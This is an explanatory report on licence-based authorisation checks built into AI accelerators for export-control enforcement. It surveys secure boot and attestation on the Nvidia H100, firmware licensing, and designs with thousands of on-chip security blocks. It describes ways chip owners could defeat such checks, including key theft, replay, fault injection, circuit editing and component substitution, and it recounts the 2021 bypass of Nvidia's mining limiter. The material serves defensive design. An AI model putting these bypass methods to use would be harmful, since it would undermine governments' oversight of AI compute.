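# Tamper resistance for AI chips through many interacting authorisation checks

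## Authorisation checks on AI chips and the ways to defeat them

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. An authorisation check is a test, built into the accelerator or the server around it, that decides whether the accelerator may keep running. An outside party, the authoriser, uses a secret key to issue licences, which are short messages that each permit a limited amount of further use. The authoriser could be a national regulator, the chip's maker or several governments acting together. When a licence runs out and no new one arrives, the accelerator stops or slows down. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a commercial precedent, Intel's On Demand scheme, in which customers buy licences to unlock functions of a chip.

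Governments are interested in such checks because they continue to work after a chip is sold. The United States has restricted exports of advanced accelerators since October 2022, but Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) point out in *5G CATS* that these rules govern sales, not where a chip ends up. In the smuggling cases they review, including an indictment over more than $300 million of servers, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later. Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that approval has to expire by itself because no "off" signal can reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. The chip therefore has to stop unless it receives a fresh licence.

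The value of an authorisation check depends on how difficult and expensive it is for the chip's owner to bypass. Most work on chip security protects the user against outsiders, but here the user may be the attacker, as O'Gara and colleagues note. Rajaraman and colleagues assume an owner who controls the server's software, network, power supply and physical surroundings. The think tank CNAS (2024) warned that companies do not typically design commercial chip security to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

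### One controller for eight accelerators

A server with eight accelerators might use one controller, a small separate chip on the mainboard, to make the authorisation check for all eight. While the controller has a valid licence, it keeps an enable signal on, and the accelerators run as long as the signal is present.

To start a round of approval, the controller generates a nonce, a number used only once, and sends it to the authoriser, probably over the owner's network. The authoriser writes the nonce into a licence and signs it digitally with a private key. The controller stores only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them, so somebody who takes the controller apart and reads everything inside it still cannot sign a licence. If the signature is genuine and the nonce is the one the controller has just sent, the controller raises its usage allowance, a counter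 that falls as the accelerators work. When the counter reaches zero, the enable signal turns off.

Even if the controller works as designed, the owner can replace it with a chip that keeps the signal on permanently. The eight accelerators will then run, because they test only for that signal. Replacing one part therefore unlocks eight accelerators, and replacing 1,250 would unlock 10,000. A stronger signature scheme would not prevent this, since the new controller never checks a signature.

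One response is to move the check closer to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Rajaraman and colleagues, whose design verifies a chip's location over a 5G radio link, put the radio, the cryptographic circuit and the switch inside the accelerator's own package, so the verification path avoids the baseboard management controller, the small computer that administers a server. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) likewise favours processors on the accelerator's main die (the piece of silicon that does the computing), because they are harder to tamper with and have direct access to the chip's state. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) observes that when the same chip runs the work and verifies it, better security may mean delaying or redesigning the whole chip, against its maker's commercial interest. Moving a single check onto the die also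 still leaves an attacker with only one check to defeat.

### Keys, roots of trust and fingerprints

A symmetric key is simpler than a signature key pair because one secret both produces and verifies a message. Petrie proposes symmetric keys for some checking circuits in case quantum computers one day break the common public-key methods. But this puts the secret on the chip, where an attacker can try to read it. He would give every circuit a different secret, so that reading one does not unlock the rest.

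The root of trust is the part of a chip that holds the keys and code on which all its other security claims depend. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the H100's root of trust starts from keys fused into the chip at manufacture. When the chip starts up, it verifies that its firmware, the low-level software that manages it, carries a valid signature. Any weakness in the root of trust also weakens the protections built on it. *BARE-AI* (2026) describes a design that uses on-chip monitors to detect tampering with an AI model's stored numbers, and acknowledges that if an attacker compromises the trusted firmware, the protection falls back to whatever the underlying platform provides.

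Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it runs. The statement can be trusted only if the device's private key stays inside the device. An owner who reads the key can load it into a different chip, which can then sign statements as if it were the original.

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit or material that derives a unique value from random variations in its manufacture. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) likens this value to a fingerprint. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish PUFs made from a chip's memory cells, which can identify the chip but don't protect the circuits around them, from PUFs made from an enclosure, which tie a secret key to the enclosure's physical state. Damaging the enclosure changes the value, so the chip can no longer reconstruct the key.

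An antifuse is a memory cell that a high voltage permanently changes. Designers can store keys in antifuses, or burn one for each licence to make a counter that can only go up. Petrie estimates that 2,000 antifuse bits would cover daily licences for five years. He warns that an attacker may be able to cut off the voltage needed for writing, because it comes from outside the checking circuit.

### Five ways to defeat a check

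Forging approval means producing a licence that the authoriser never issued. This requires a flaw in the signature algorithm or its implementation, a powerful enough quantum computer, or the authoriser's private key. Theft of the key is the worst case, because the thief can sign unlimited licences that every chip relying on that key will accept.

Replay uses a genuine licence again, or uses it on a second machine. O'Gara and colleagues describe a defence in which licences carry a rising serial number and the identity of one device, and the chip rejects a number lower than the last it used. That requires memory which survives a power cut, and they warn that an attacker may time the cut so that the chip never records the new number. A random nonce avoids the need for such memory. With nonces of 128 bits, Petrie puts the chance that a new one matches any earlier licence at about 10⁻²⁵, assuming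 36 trillion earlier licences. (His own inputs, a thousand checking circuits on each of a million chips with two licences a day for five years, multiply out to 3.65 trillion, which makes a match ten times less likely still.)

An attacker can also leave the check intact and get around it. Petrie considers an attacker who rewrites a workload to use only paths through the chip that no check controls. He proposes auditing the chip's layout to confirm that several checks control every path. Tampering with the usage meter also gets around the check, because the allowance then never runs down. In fault injection, a brief voltage or laser disturbance makes the chip compute wrongly during the check, so that it skips the check or gets the wrong result. In the eight-accelerator server, an attacker could bypass the controller without removing it by supplying an enable signal from elsewhere on the board.

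An attacker can also defeat a check by altering its circuit. Laboratories do this with a focused ion beam (FIB), a tool that cuts and adds connections inside a finished chip. It is unclear whether such alterations are getting easier or harder. O'Gara and colleagues report that ion beams and electron microscopes are getting cheaper, but that chip features are shrinking and the layers of wiring above them are multiplying. An attacker may also alter the chip before it is sold. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) warns that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other security mechanism.

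Substitution replaces a genuine component with one that skips or fakes the check, as with the controller. There is some evidence that workshops could do this in volume. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in data centres. Those assembly lines did not have to defeat an authorisation check, so they are evidence of skill with boards and components but not of skill at defeating security. O'Gara and colleagues suggest component pairing as a remedy, in which parts compare identifiers and do not work in a new combination. In practice, pairing needs keys and attestation, because an identifier that anybody can copy would give little protection.

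### Resistance, evidence and response

Writers on the subject use "tamper-proof" loosely, but O'Gara and colleagues define it and three related terms more carefully. A tamper-proof measure makes tampering impossible within the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker. A tamper-resistant measure raises the cost beyond the budget of some attackers but not all. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector detect tampering quickly and cheaply but does not prevent it. Tamper-responsive hardware, which O'Gara and colleagues call "tamper-respondent", detects an intrusion and acts on it, usually by zeroisation, the automatic erasure of secret keys. Reuel and colleagues also include permanent self-destruction as a response.

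These properties help only if they protect something the attacker needs. Suppose the server's controller had a casing that nobody could open without wiping its keys. The attacker in the example doesn't need to open it, because the replacement controller works without any of the original's secrets. Zeroisation would hinder the attack if the accelerators could not run without a key that the original controller held.

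Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence that tamper protection works in practice. A hardware security expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* said that security researchers had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module (a hardened device for storing keys) they had got hold of. This is one person's recollection from 2024, and no count supports it. Even if it is accurate, it concerns individual devices in a laboratory, and a licensing scheme for AI chips could still work if individual chips were broken.

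### Who attacks, and with what

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. Commercial actors want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties. They mostly attack the logic, by exploiting weakly protected firmware or mistakes in the code that validates licences, or by restructuring workloads so that monitoring misclassifies them. Ansari thinks current techniques can in principle deal with these attacks. Well-funded non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions can add physical methods that use commercially available equipment, such as causing voltage faults or reading a key from a chip's power consumption, but only on selected chips and not on an industrial scale. Nation-states have specialised laboratories that can edit circuits, probe live signals and reverse-engineer a whole design. Ansari thinks editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for them, and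 considers a backdoor inserted at the factory the more serious danger. He gives no cost estimate for the editing, so this claim rests on his expert judgement.

He then proposes a standard for each type of attacker. For commercial and non-state attackers, circumvention should cost more than compliance. An attack by a state should leave evidence that inspectors can find later. This follows the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies that states do not divert nuclear material.

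The first half of this holds only if the attacker could comply. A buyer subject to an export ban cannot get a licence at any price, so the comparison for that buyer is with other sources of computing power: older chips without a check, domestic chips, or rented machines abroad. The second half holds only if the state minds being caught. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings for this reason. Evidence deters a covert attacker, who will spend heavily but wants to stay hidden, but it does not deter an open attacker, who is indifferent to discovery.

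Petrie aims to withstand stronger attackers than Ansari does. The main threat he considers is a non-state project with about $1 billion and serious hardware expertise, trying to unlock chips covertly and at scale. The more ambitious threat is a state that possesses the chips and attacks them openly, and that may know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography and have a role in making the chips. In both cases, his goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips.

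### How many chips, at what cost each

Some early thinking aimed for absolute tamper resistance. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), a proposal for accelerators that enforce agreed rules on themselves, called for hardware that detects any attempt at physical tampering and disables the chip. Nobody can demonstrate that hardware does this, and a single successful attack would prove that it doesn't. Petrie's goal can be met to varying degrees. It allows an attacker to unlock one chip, or fifty, as long as the attack can't be scaled to 10,000.

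Petrie does not derive the figure of 10,000 chips, but other sources help show its scale. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), 10,000 H100-class accelerators draw about 10 megawatts, and satellites may fail to find data centres below roughly that size. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so 10,000 is about one in 2,000 of them. Hundreds of thousands or more of the 20.2 million have no known owner. O'Gara and colleagues (2025) gave more than 100,000 H100s as typical for frontier training, so Petrie's goal would stop projects a tenth that size.

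A $1 billion project that needs 10,000 working accelerators has at most $100,000 for each, and less after paying for the chips, the laboratory and the specimens it ruins. The attacker pays for research once and for work on every machine. The five ways of defeating a check differ greatly in their cost per machine. A stolen signing key or a flaw in shared firmware costs almost nothing to use on each additional chip. Substituting the controller takes one part and some labour for every eight accelerators. Editing a circuit with an ion beam takes laboratory time on every chip, and several edits take several times as long.

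In computer security, a defender usually has to stop every attack, because an attacker needs only one success. Petrie argues that chip locking can reverse this. If a chip contains thousands of checks (he calls the circuits that make them security blocks), and each controls an operation the chip needs, the attacker has to defeat them all and leave the chip working. Suppose an attack on one check succeeds 99% of the time and ruins the chip when it fails. If a chip has a thousand checks that must each be attacked separately, and the attempts succeed or fail independently, about one chip in 23,000 survives (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰).

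It is unclear whether an attacker must defeat all the checks or only most of them. Petrie writes in one place of circumventing every block and in another of disabling the majority. The answer depends on whether software can route work around the parts of the chip that have stopped. If it can, an attacker content with half the chip needs to defeat only the checks in that half.

The more important condition is that the checks be independent. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) makes a similar case for paperwork and inspections, arguing that anyone can evade one measure, but each makes evasion harder, and the difficulty compounds when enforcers use several together. It compounds only if each measure takes separate effort to evade. When one flaw or attack defeats many checks at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure, the calculation above reduces to the odds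 of beating a single check. Eight accelerators that depend on the same enable signal have this problem, and so do ten thousand circuits that accept the same stolen key. Petrie's partial remedy is to build several kinds of check into each chip, some using different cryptography and some using none.

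## A single check in firmware: what current accelerators offer

Nvidia's H100 has no authorisation check, but its signed firmware and attestation provide much of what such a check would need. Proposals for offline licensing would build on these features, and the simplest version would require only a firmware update.

### Secure boot on the H100

In secure boot, each stage of a chip's start-up verifies the signature on the next stage's code before running it. Nvidia built up to this over four generations. Nertney (2023) writes in the Nvidia white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* that the V100 authenticated its firmware, the T4 also encrypted it so that attackers could not easily search it for flaws, and the Ampere generation added an external microcontroller to examine it.

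Nvidia publishes little about how the stages fit together. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the sequence from patents, open-source drivers, a forum post by an Nvidia engineer and messages intercepted on a working H100. On boards with a separate Microchip security controller, that controller first verifies the firmware of a small processor inside the accelerator. Unalterable start-up code in the processor then verifies the same firmware again. Next, the processor checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware that manages the rest of the chip. The server's driver delivers this firmware through unprotected memory, so an owner can tamper with it on the way, but the accelerator will not run the altered version.

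### Attestation and its verifier

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a private identity key into fuses on each H100 and, according to Nertney, destroys every other copy. At each full reset, the H100 derives an attestation key from the fused key and hashes (short digital fingerprints) of its firmware. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and a chain of Nvidia certificates authenticates the identity key.

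To test an accelerator, a verifier sends it a nonce of at least 128 bits. The accelerator returns the nonce in a signed report. According to Gu and colleagues, the report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier checks the certificates, queries an Nvidia service for any that the company has revoked, and compares the hashes with Nvidia's reference values. A single mismatch means the accelerator is not in the expected state.

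Nvidia runs a remote service that verifies attestation for its customers. Nertney also describes local verification for sites with no internet connection, which risks using out-of-date revocation data. Either way, the certificates and reference values come from Nvidia, so a government that used attestation to police accelerators would depend on the company's honesty and the security of its keys.

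Later generations apply the same arrangement to more chips. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes Blackwell servers in which up to eight accelerators work together over encrypted links. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the accelerator on these systems releases the keys for a protected session only after the attestation chain has passed. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the Vera Rubin NVL72 extends protection to a rack of 72 accelerators and 36 central processors.

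None of this stops an accelerator from working. Nertney lists an "off" setting in which the H100 operates normally without the confidential-computing protections. If attestation fails, a customer can withhold data or the key that decrypts a model, but the owner can still use the accelerator for other work. Attestation also typically happens only once, at start-up, as NVIDIA notes, so it gives little evidence about what happens to the chip later in a long run.

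### What Nvidia puts out of scope

Nvidia designed these protections for cloud customers who do not trust the server's operator, not for an authoriser who does not trust the owner. Nertney says they are meant to stop software attacks, rollback, replay and "basic physical attacks", but not "sophisticated physical attacks" or denial of service. His example of a basic attack is an interposer on the links to the processor or memory, but *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports an interposer attack after which Nvidia's protections can no longer be trusted. Gu and colleagues count opening the chip's package to probe its internal wiring or memory as a sophisticated attack, which they consider difficult and likely to ruin the silicon.

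Newer Nvidia material is less explicit about physical attacks. *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* excludes flaws in the customer's own applications, operators who refuse to run a job or cut it short, isolation that relies on software alone, and the security of networks and storage. Its list of exclusions does not mention physical attacks. A reply on the company's developer forum, in the thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that in one multi-accelerator mode the traffic between accelerators is unencrypted and open to physical attack, but adds that equipment to decode it may be hard to obtain.

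Outsiders cannot easily check how well the protections work. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers with confidential mode switched on and found 1,042 fields that still returned values to the server. They could not determine what all of these fields do, because Nvidia keeps the specifications private. They also found that the server could reorder, repeat or drop some commands to the accelerator, although it could not alter their encrypted contents. Neither finding breaks secure boot, but an authoriser who relied on this firmware would have to trust much that it could not inspect.

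### Offline licensing, step by step

Offline licensing adds the missing way to stop the chip. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, credits the idea to two January 2024 reports, one by Aarne, Fist and Withers at CNAS and one by Kulp and colleagues at RAND. According to Ansari's summary of the RAND report, the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic to other chips. Extra logic could limit these counts to a maximum set by a licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to meter an accelerator and the weakest against an adversary, because engineers designed the counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware.

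Petrie's design is the simplest he could devise, and he meters clock cycles instead. They track the time a chip spends running, every accelerator counts them, and a chip with several clocks could compare them to detect tampering. A licence is a small signed file containing a number of permitted cycles, the identity of one chip and a serial number. His example permits 10¹⁵ cycles, which is about a week at the 1.5 to 2 billion cycles a second typical of such chips. After secure boot, the firmware goes through this cycle:

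1. It looks in the chip's permanent memory for an unused licence. The chip's identity must match, the serial number must be higher than any used before, the number of cycles must be plausible, and the signature must match the authoriser's public key.
2. If it finds no such licence, the chip reports an error and does no computation until somebody supplies one.
3. If it finds one, it records the serial number permanently and raises the usage allowance by the licensed amount.
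4. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and the firmware returns to the first step.

The licences can be sent by any route, including email, so the scheme also works for accelerators that are never connected to the internet. In this version, an accelerator loses the rest of its current allowance when it is powered off.

### Rollback protection

An owner could avoid a licence check added by a firmware update by going back to older firmware. Every H100 sold so far can run versions without the check, and secure boot will accept them because they carry Nvidia's genuine signature. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number that can only go up. Petrie proposes that the factory raise this number on new chips and that owners be asked to raise it on chips already sold, using attestation to prove that they have done so.

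Nvidia's product brief for the H100, which Petrie quotes, attributes rollback protection to the external security controller, which an attacker could replace. If only the controller enforces the minimum firmware version, a replacement could allow old firmware to load, and that firmware would still pass the accelerator's internal signature check. It is unclear whether the accelerator also enforces its own minimum version.

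One-way memory could also count used licences, but Petrie guesses that an existing chip has only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. At one bit per licence, making 100 bits last five years would require licences of about 18 days, and 20 bits would require licences of three months. With longer licences, the authoriser would have to wait longer for a chip to stop working. A chip also loses its remaining allowance when it is switched off, so every restart would use up a bit. Petrie's alternative is a nonce at each start-up, which makes the system more complex.

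### Where one failure is enough

Petrie goes through the attacks on his design and suggests countermeasures. How far one success spreads depends on what the chips have in common.

| What fails | What the attacker gains | How far one success spreads | Petrie's countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker's signing key | Firmware with no licence check | Every chip that trusts the key | Protect the key, including from insiders |
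| Authoriser's signing key | Unlimited licences | Every chip under the scheme | Require several regulators to sign, for example two-thirds of them |
| One flawed firmware release | A way past the check | Every chip whose ratchet still admits that release | Test before release; afterwards, fix the flaw and raise the ratchet |
| Permanent memory | Reuse of old firmware or licences | Usually one chip | One-way fuses, or a nonce at start-up |
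| Chip identity | One licence for many chips | Every chip whose identity the attacker can change | An identity that is very hard to modify |
| Usage meter | An allowance that does not fall | Usually one chip | Compare several readings and cancel the allowance if they disagree |
| Test of the allowance | A chip that runs on at zero | One chip, or all if software can avoid the test | Tie the test to operations the chip must perform often |

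The maker's signing key is at least as powerful as the authoriser's. The firmware image contains the authoriser's public key, so anyone who can sign firmware can replace that key or delete the check. Requiring several regulators to sign each licence does not prevent this.

### The mining limiter of 2021

Nvidia has already tried to restrict what its customers do with their chips. In early 2021 people were buying graphics cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. TechSpot's *Nvidia beta driver removes GeForce RTX 3060 crypto mining limiter* cites an estimated profit of more than $180 a month from a single RTX 3070. Nvidia wanted more cards to reach gamers, so it announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect mining and run it at about half speed.

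Sceptics asked whether a different driver would remove the limit. An Nvidia spokesman replied that it was "not just a driver thing" and, according to Tom's Hardware, described a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. Nvidia also said that going back to an older driver would not restore mining speed, XDA Developers reported. The company first told PC Gamer that the software "cannot be hacked to remove the limiter", then said only that end users could not remove it.

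The card went on sale on 25 February 2021, and the limiter held for 18 days. bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021) dates the first substantiated bypass to 15 March and mentions a method that needed a modified driver and firmware. TechPowerUp soon reported that two German test sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, had independently confirmed that Nvidia's own beta driver, version 470.05, restored full mining speed without any modification. Nvidia admitted to HotHardware that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" which removed the limiter in some configurations. The company withdrew the driver, but copies were already widely available online.

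TechPowerUp concluded that the limiter had been in the driver all along and that the handshake claim was false. It is also possible that the chip and firmware did check that the driver was genuine, but that this made no difference because the driver really did come from Nvidia. On either explanation, the driver was the only one of the three components that decided whether to limit mining. A mistake in the driver was therefore a common-mode failure, and any additional component that trusted Nvidia's drivers would have failed too. For an independent check, the chip would have had to detect mining itself and slow down regardless of what the driver did.

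Petrie expects a licence check to be simpler to build than the limiter, since it does not have to distinguish between kinds of work. But a simpler check would not have prevented the leak, which had nothing to do with the difficulty of detecting mining. The equivalent accident in a licensing scheme would be the release of signed firmware with the check switched off for internal testing, which secure boot would accept. Nvidia could issue a corrected version and raise the ratchet, but this would only affect accelerators whose owners installed the correction, and an owner who wanted to avoid licensing would keep the leaked version.

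### What a firmware check can still do

Firmware's main advantage is that it can reach accelerators already in use. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months, a more robust version six months, and deployment up to a year, although he did not have the details of any chip's internal design. The CNAS report, as Ansari cites it, estimates that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop fully and another four years to spread widely. Firmware and hardware checks can also share a licence format, so an authoriser could start with firmware and keep the same approval process when better hardware arrives.

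A firmware check is also likely to deter ordinary companies. A cloud provider with thousands of accelerators needs warranties, repairs and future purchases from Nvidia, and would risk all of them by avoiding a licence. Without a leaked key or a software flaw, it would have to attack the hardware of each accelerator, which Petrie thinks might need expensive equipment and be hard to do reliably thousands of times. Ansari likewise recommends adapted counters for near-term domestic regulation, where providers cooperate. The check is harder to impose on accelerators that smugglers already hold, because their owners have no warranty to lose and no reason to install the update.

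## Thousands of checks inside one chip

The check has to be in the silicon when the chip leaves the factory to reach owners who would refuse an update. Petrie published such a design in September 2025. It puts thousands of security blocks into each accelerator, and each block checks licences without relying on the others or on the chip's firmware. A leaked firmware release, like the Nvidia driver that undid the mining limiter, would therefore not switch them off.

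The design has no prototype. Ansari puts hardware off-switches in the third of his four readiness classes, which covers mechanisms that are technically plausible but undemonstrated. The figures for size and speed are therefore estimates, mostly from circuits designed for smart cards and radio tags.

### One block, from power-on to halt

When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero and its operation is disabled. Each block first generates a nonce, here a random 128-bit number. The randomness comes from a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose output keeps flipping with small, unpredictable variations in timing. Petrie cites a published generator that needs about 70 transistors. He suggests combining several sources so that an attacker who biases one does not control the nonce.

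A microcontroller on the chip, perhaps one of the small processors that Nvidia already includes, collects the nonces and exports them to the owner, who forwards them to the authoriser. The microcontroller needs little security, because if it or the owner alters a nonce, the licence that comes back does not match and the block stays off.

The authoriser signs each nonce with its private key and returns the result as a licence. The block checks the licence against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. Petrie prefers this to writing the key into the chip after manufacture, when it could be misconfigured by accident or on purpose. As in the single controller, a valid licence raises the allowance, and work stops when the allowance runs out. But each block keeps its own count, lowers it by one each time its operation is used, and halts only that operation when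 the count reaches zero.

The signature check takes up most of the circuit. Petrie uses ECDSA, a common signature scheme based on elliptic curves, whose points can be "added" by a special rule. The private key is a number d. The public key Q is the sum of d copies of a fixed, public point P. On a large enough curve, nobody knows a practical way to compute d from Q.

A signature consists of two numbers, r and s. Wenger, Feldhofer and Felber (2010), in *Low-Resource Hardware Design of an Elliptic Curve Processor for Contactless Devices*, set out how a small circuit verifies one:

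1. It confirms that r and s lie between 1 and n − 1, where n is a fixed number belonging to the curve.
2. It computes e, a hash of the signed message. For a security block, the message is the nonce.
3. It computes u₁ = e/s and u₂ = r/s, dividing modulo n.
4. It computes the point X = u₁P + u₂Q.
5. It accepts the signature if the x-coordinate of X, modulo n, equals r.

The fourth step is slow because multiplying a point by a large number takes hundreds of additions. Wenger and colleagues report that this kind of multiplication takes up about 95% of the running time.

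### Why the chip stops by default, and why it counts operations

Approval expires by itself because an order to stop might never reach a disconnected chip. But honest owners also lose the use of their chips when a connection fails. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, which leaves time for repairs. As a fallback, the nonces and licences could travel by satellite or on a storage device carried to the site.

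If licences instead expired on a fixed date, each block would need a clock that kept time without power and that the owner could not slow down or reset. This is hard to arrange when the owner controls the chip's power supply and surroundings. Counting operations avoids the problem, because an owner who runs the chip at half speed makes a licence last twice as long but gets no extra operations from it.

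The counter can be small. A block that performs one operation every nanosecond performs 86.4 trillion in a day. A 46-bit counter counts only to about 70 trillion, so a one-day licence needs 47 bits.

Counting operations also means that the authoriser decides how much a chip may do, but not when it must stop. A chip that works for one hour in every 24 could stretch a one-day licence over 24 days, provided it stayed switched on. Losing power resets the allowance to zero. This stops an owner from storing up allowances on chips in a warehouse, but also means every restart needs a new round of licences.

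Blocks will also use up their allowances at different rates, since one might count additions and another data packets. If every block received the same amount, the busiest would run out first and stop the whole chip. The authoriser therefore has to give every block enough for the busiest one, or give different kinds of block different amounts. If it gives the less busy blocks too much, an owner could look for workloads that rely mostly on them.

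### An operation the chip needs

A security block does some of the chip's own work, unlike the controller in the eight-accelerator server, which only supplied a signal that a replacement could also supply. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that sends a data packet left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. An attacker who cuts out the block also cuts out the switch, so packets no longer reach the right place. Other blocks could perform additions. A calculation that passes through thousands of these blocks will come out wrong if some of them do not work.

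Each check must guard an operation that every useful workload needs. Chip makers routinely switch off defective cores and sell the rest of the chip, so an accelerator can work without some of its arithmetic units. A link that all data must cross is much harder to do without.

Timing also limits where the blocks can go. A signal has to get through each stage of a chip within one clock cycle, and an extra circuit on a path that already takes the whole cycle would slow the chip down. Petrie would put the blocks on paths with time to spare. He acknowledges that thousands of blocks could complicate the physical layout, although designers routinely use established methods to build third-party circuits into their chips.

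Giving the block an essential operation protects it against removal but not against every alteration. Inside the block, a signal has to turn the switch on when the allowance is above zero, and an attacker who could hold that signal on would not need a licence. Petrie suggests placing the most important security transistors directly beside those of the switch, so that altering one risks damaging the other. He would also give each block several redundant allowance counters, so that a single alteration is not enough, and produce several layouts of the same circuit, so that an attacker would have to work out a new alteration for each.

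Ansari thinks the design's strength is its redundancy and its weakness is that the blocks lie exposed across the chip, with no single protected boundary around them. For international verification, he favours a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, which is easier to harden but is a single point of failure.

### The transistor budget

Petrie estimates the size of a block from its signature circuit, which he puts at about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add about 0.5% to the total.

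The figure of 9,000 gates comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011), which describes a processor with a total size of 8,958 gate equivalents. One gate equivalent is the area of a simple logic gate. The total appears to include memory, because a closely related processor by the same engineers comes to 9,301 with its memory counted. The processor multiplies points on a curve, which is the slowest step of a signature check but not the whole check. One multiplication takes 285,000 clock cycles.

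The same engineers measured complete signature checks in a companion paper, *Exploring the Design Space of Prime Field vs. Binary Field ECC-Hardware Implementations* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011). To verify a signature, the circuit needs 15,747 gates and 1.42 million cycles on one kind of curve, and 16,618 gates and 0.89 million cycles on the other. In both cases, memory for the program and data takes up about three-quarters of the area.

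At four transistors per gate, a full signature circuit has 63,000 to 66,000 transistors, about 1.6 times Petrie's allowance for the entire block. Ten thousand such circuits would add about 0.8% to an H100's transistor count. This corrected figure is still below his looser limit of 1%.

The checks would be fast enough and use little energy. At 100 million cycles a second, well below the speed of an accelerator's main clock, a check would take between 9 and 14 milliseconds, and all the blocks could run their checks at the same time. Wenger and Hutter give 57 microjoules for a check on the first kind of curve, so 10,000 blocks would use a little over half a joule. An accelerator that draws a kilowatt uses that much in less than a millisecond.

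A designer might therefore accept an even slower circuit to make it smaller, but some ways of saving area would weaken the design. The program memory takes up nearly half of the first circuit and has the same contents in every block. Sharing one copy between neighbouring blocks would save a lot of area, but an attacker who altered the shared copy would defeat all of those blocks at once.

Shortening the curve would also be a poor way to shrink the block. The processor Petrie cites uses a 163-bit curve, and the full signature circuits use 191 and 192 bits, while 256 bits is a common choice today. The number of steps in the best known general attack doubles with every two bits, from about 2⁸² at 163 bits to 2¹²⁸ at 256. An attacker who broke the curve could produce licences for every block that relied on the key. Longer curves need more memory and more cycles, so a real block would probably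 be somewhat larger than these circuits.

### One thousand blocks or ten thousand

Petrie refers to "thousands" of blocks without settling on a number. He assumes 10,000 in his area estimate. In his nonce calculation he names 1,000, but his total of 36 trillion licences effectively corresponds to 10,000. His figure for the data that a chip must export is about right for 1,000 blocks or slightly fewer. The table gives each quantity for 1,000 and 10,000 blocks, and the figures in the middle two columns are calculated from his inputs.

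| Quantity | 1,000 blocks | 10,000 blocks | Petrie's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an H100's transistors, at 40,000 per block | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Nonces that a chip exports in each round | 16 kB | 160 kB | About 10 kB |
| Licences for a million chips over five years, at two a day per block | 3.65 trillion | 36.5 trillion | 36 trillion |
| Signatures per second for those chips | 23,000 | 231,000 | Not given |

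None of the differences makes the design unworkable, but an authoriser that signs tens or hundreds of thousands of times a second cannot keep its private key offline in a safe.

The exported data may matter more to some owners. Petrie expects objections from data centres that have no outside connection, since somebody could use the nonces to smuggle data out. Random numbers are especially suspect because an owner cannot tell a random number from an encrypted message of the same length.

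### Is the budget too tight?

Ansari objects that 40,000 transistors leave too little room for protection. The well-funded non-state groups in his second tier could use side-channel attacks, which infer a secret from a circuit's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions, and voltage glitches, which might corrupt the licence check or the allowance counter. Designers of smart cards and payment terminals defend against such attacks by making calculations take the same time whatever the secret is, mixing secret values with random ones (masking), and adding glitch detectors. Ansari judges from the area these measures take up in such devices that the transistor budget "appears tight", but he gives no figure of his own.

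Part of this objection does not apply to the main design. Masking and constant-time calculation protect secrets, and a block that holds only a public key has none, though it still needs protection against glitches. Petrie suggests adding detectors that reset the allowance, and randomly varying when the blocks make their checks so that one disturbance does not hit them all mid-check. These measures and the redundant counters take up area, and it is unclear whether his figure of 40,000 transistors includes them.

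The objection applies fully to blocks that store a secret key. Published circuits for AES, the standard cipher for encrypting with a shared key, show how much chip area protection can add. Moradi, Poschmann and colleagues built an unprotected AES circuit with 2,400 gates, the smallest reported at the time. *An Efficient Side-Channel Protected AES Implementation with Arbitrary Protection Order* (Gross, Mangard and Korak, 2016) describes a version with basic side-channel protection that needs about 6,000 gates. According to *Masking AES with d + 1 Shares in Hardware*, the first AES circuit to use one widely studied form of masking took 11,100. The two protected circuits are therefore about 2.5 and 4.6 times the size of the unprotected one.

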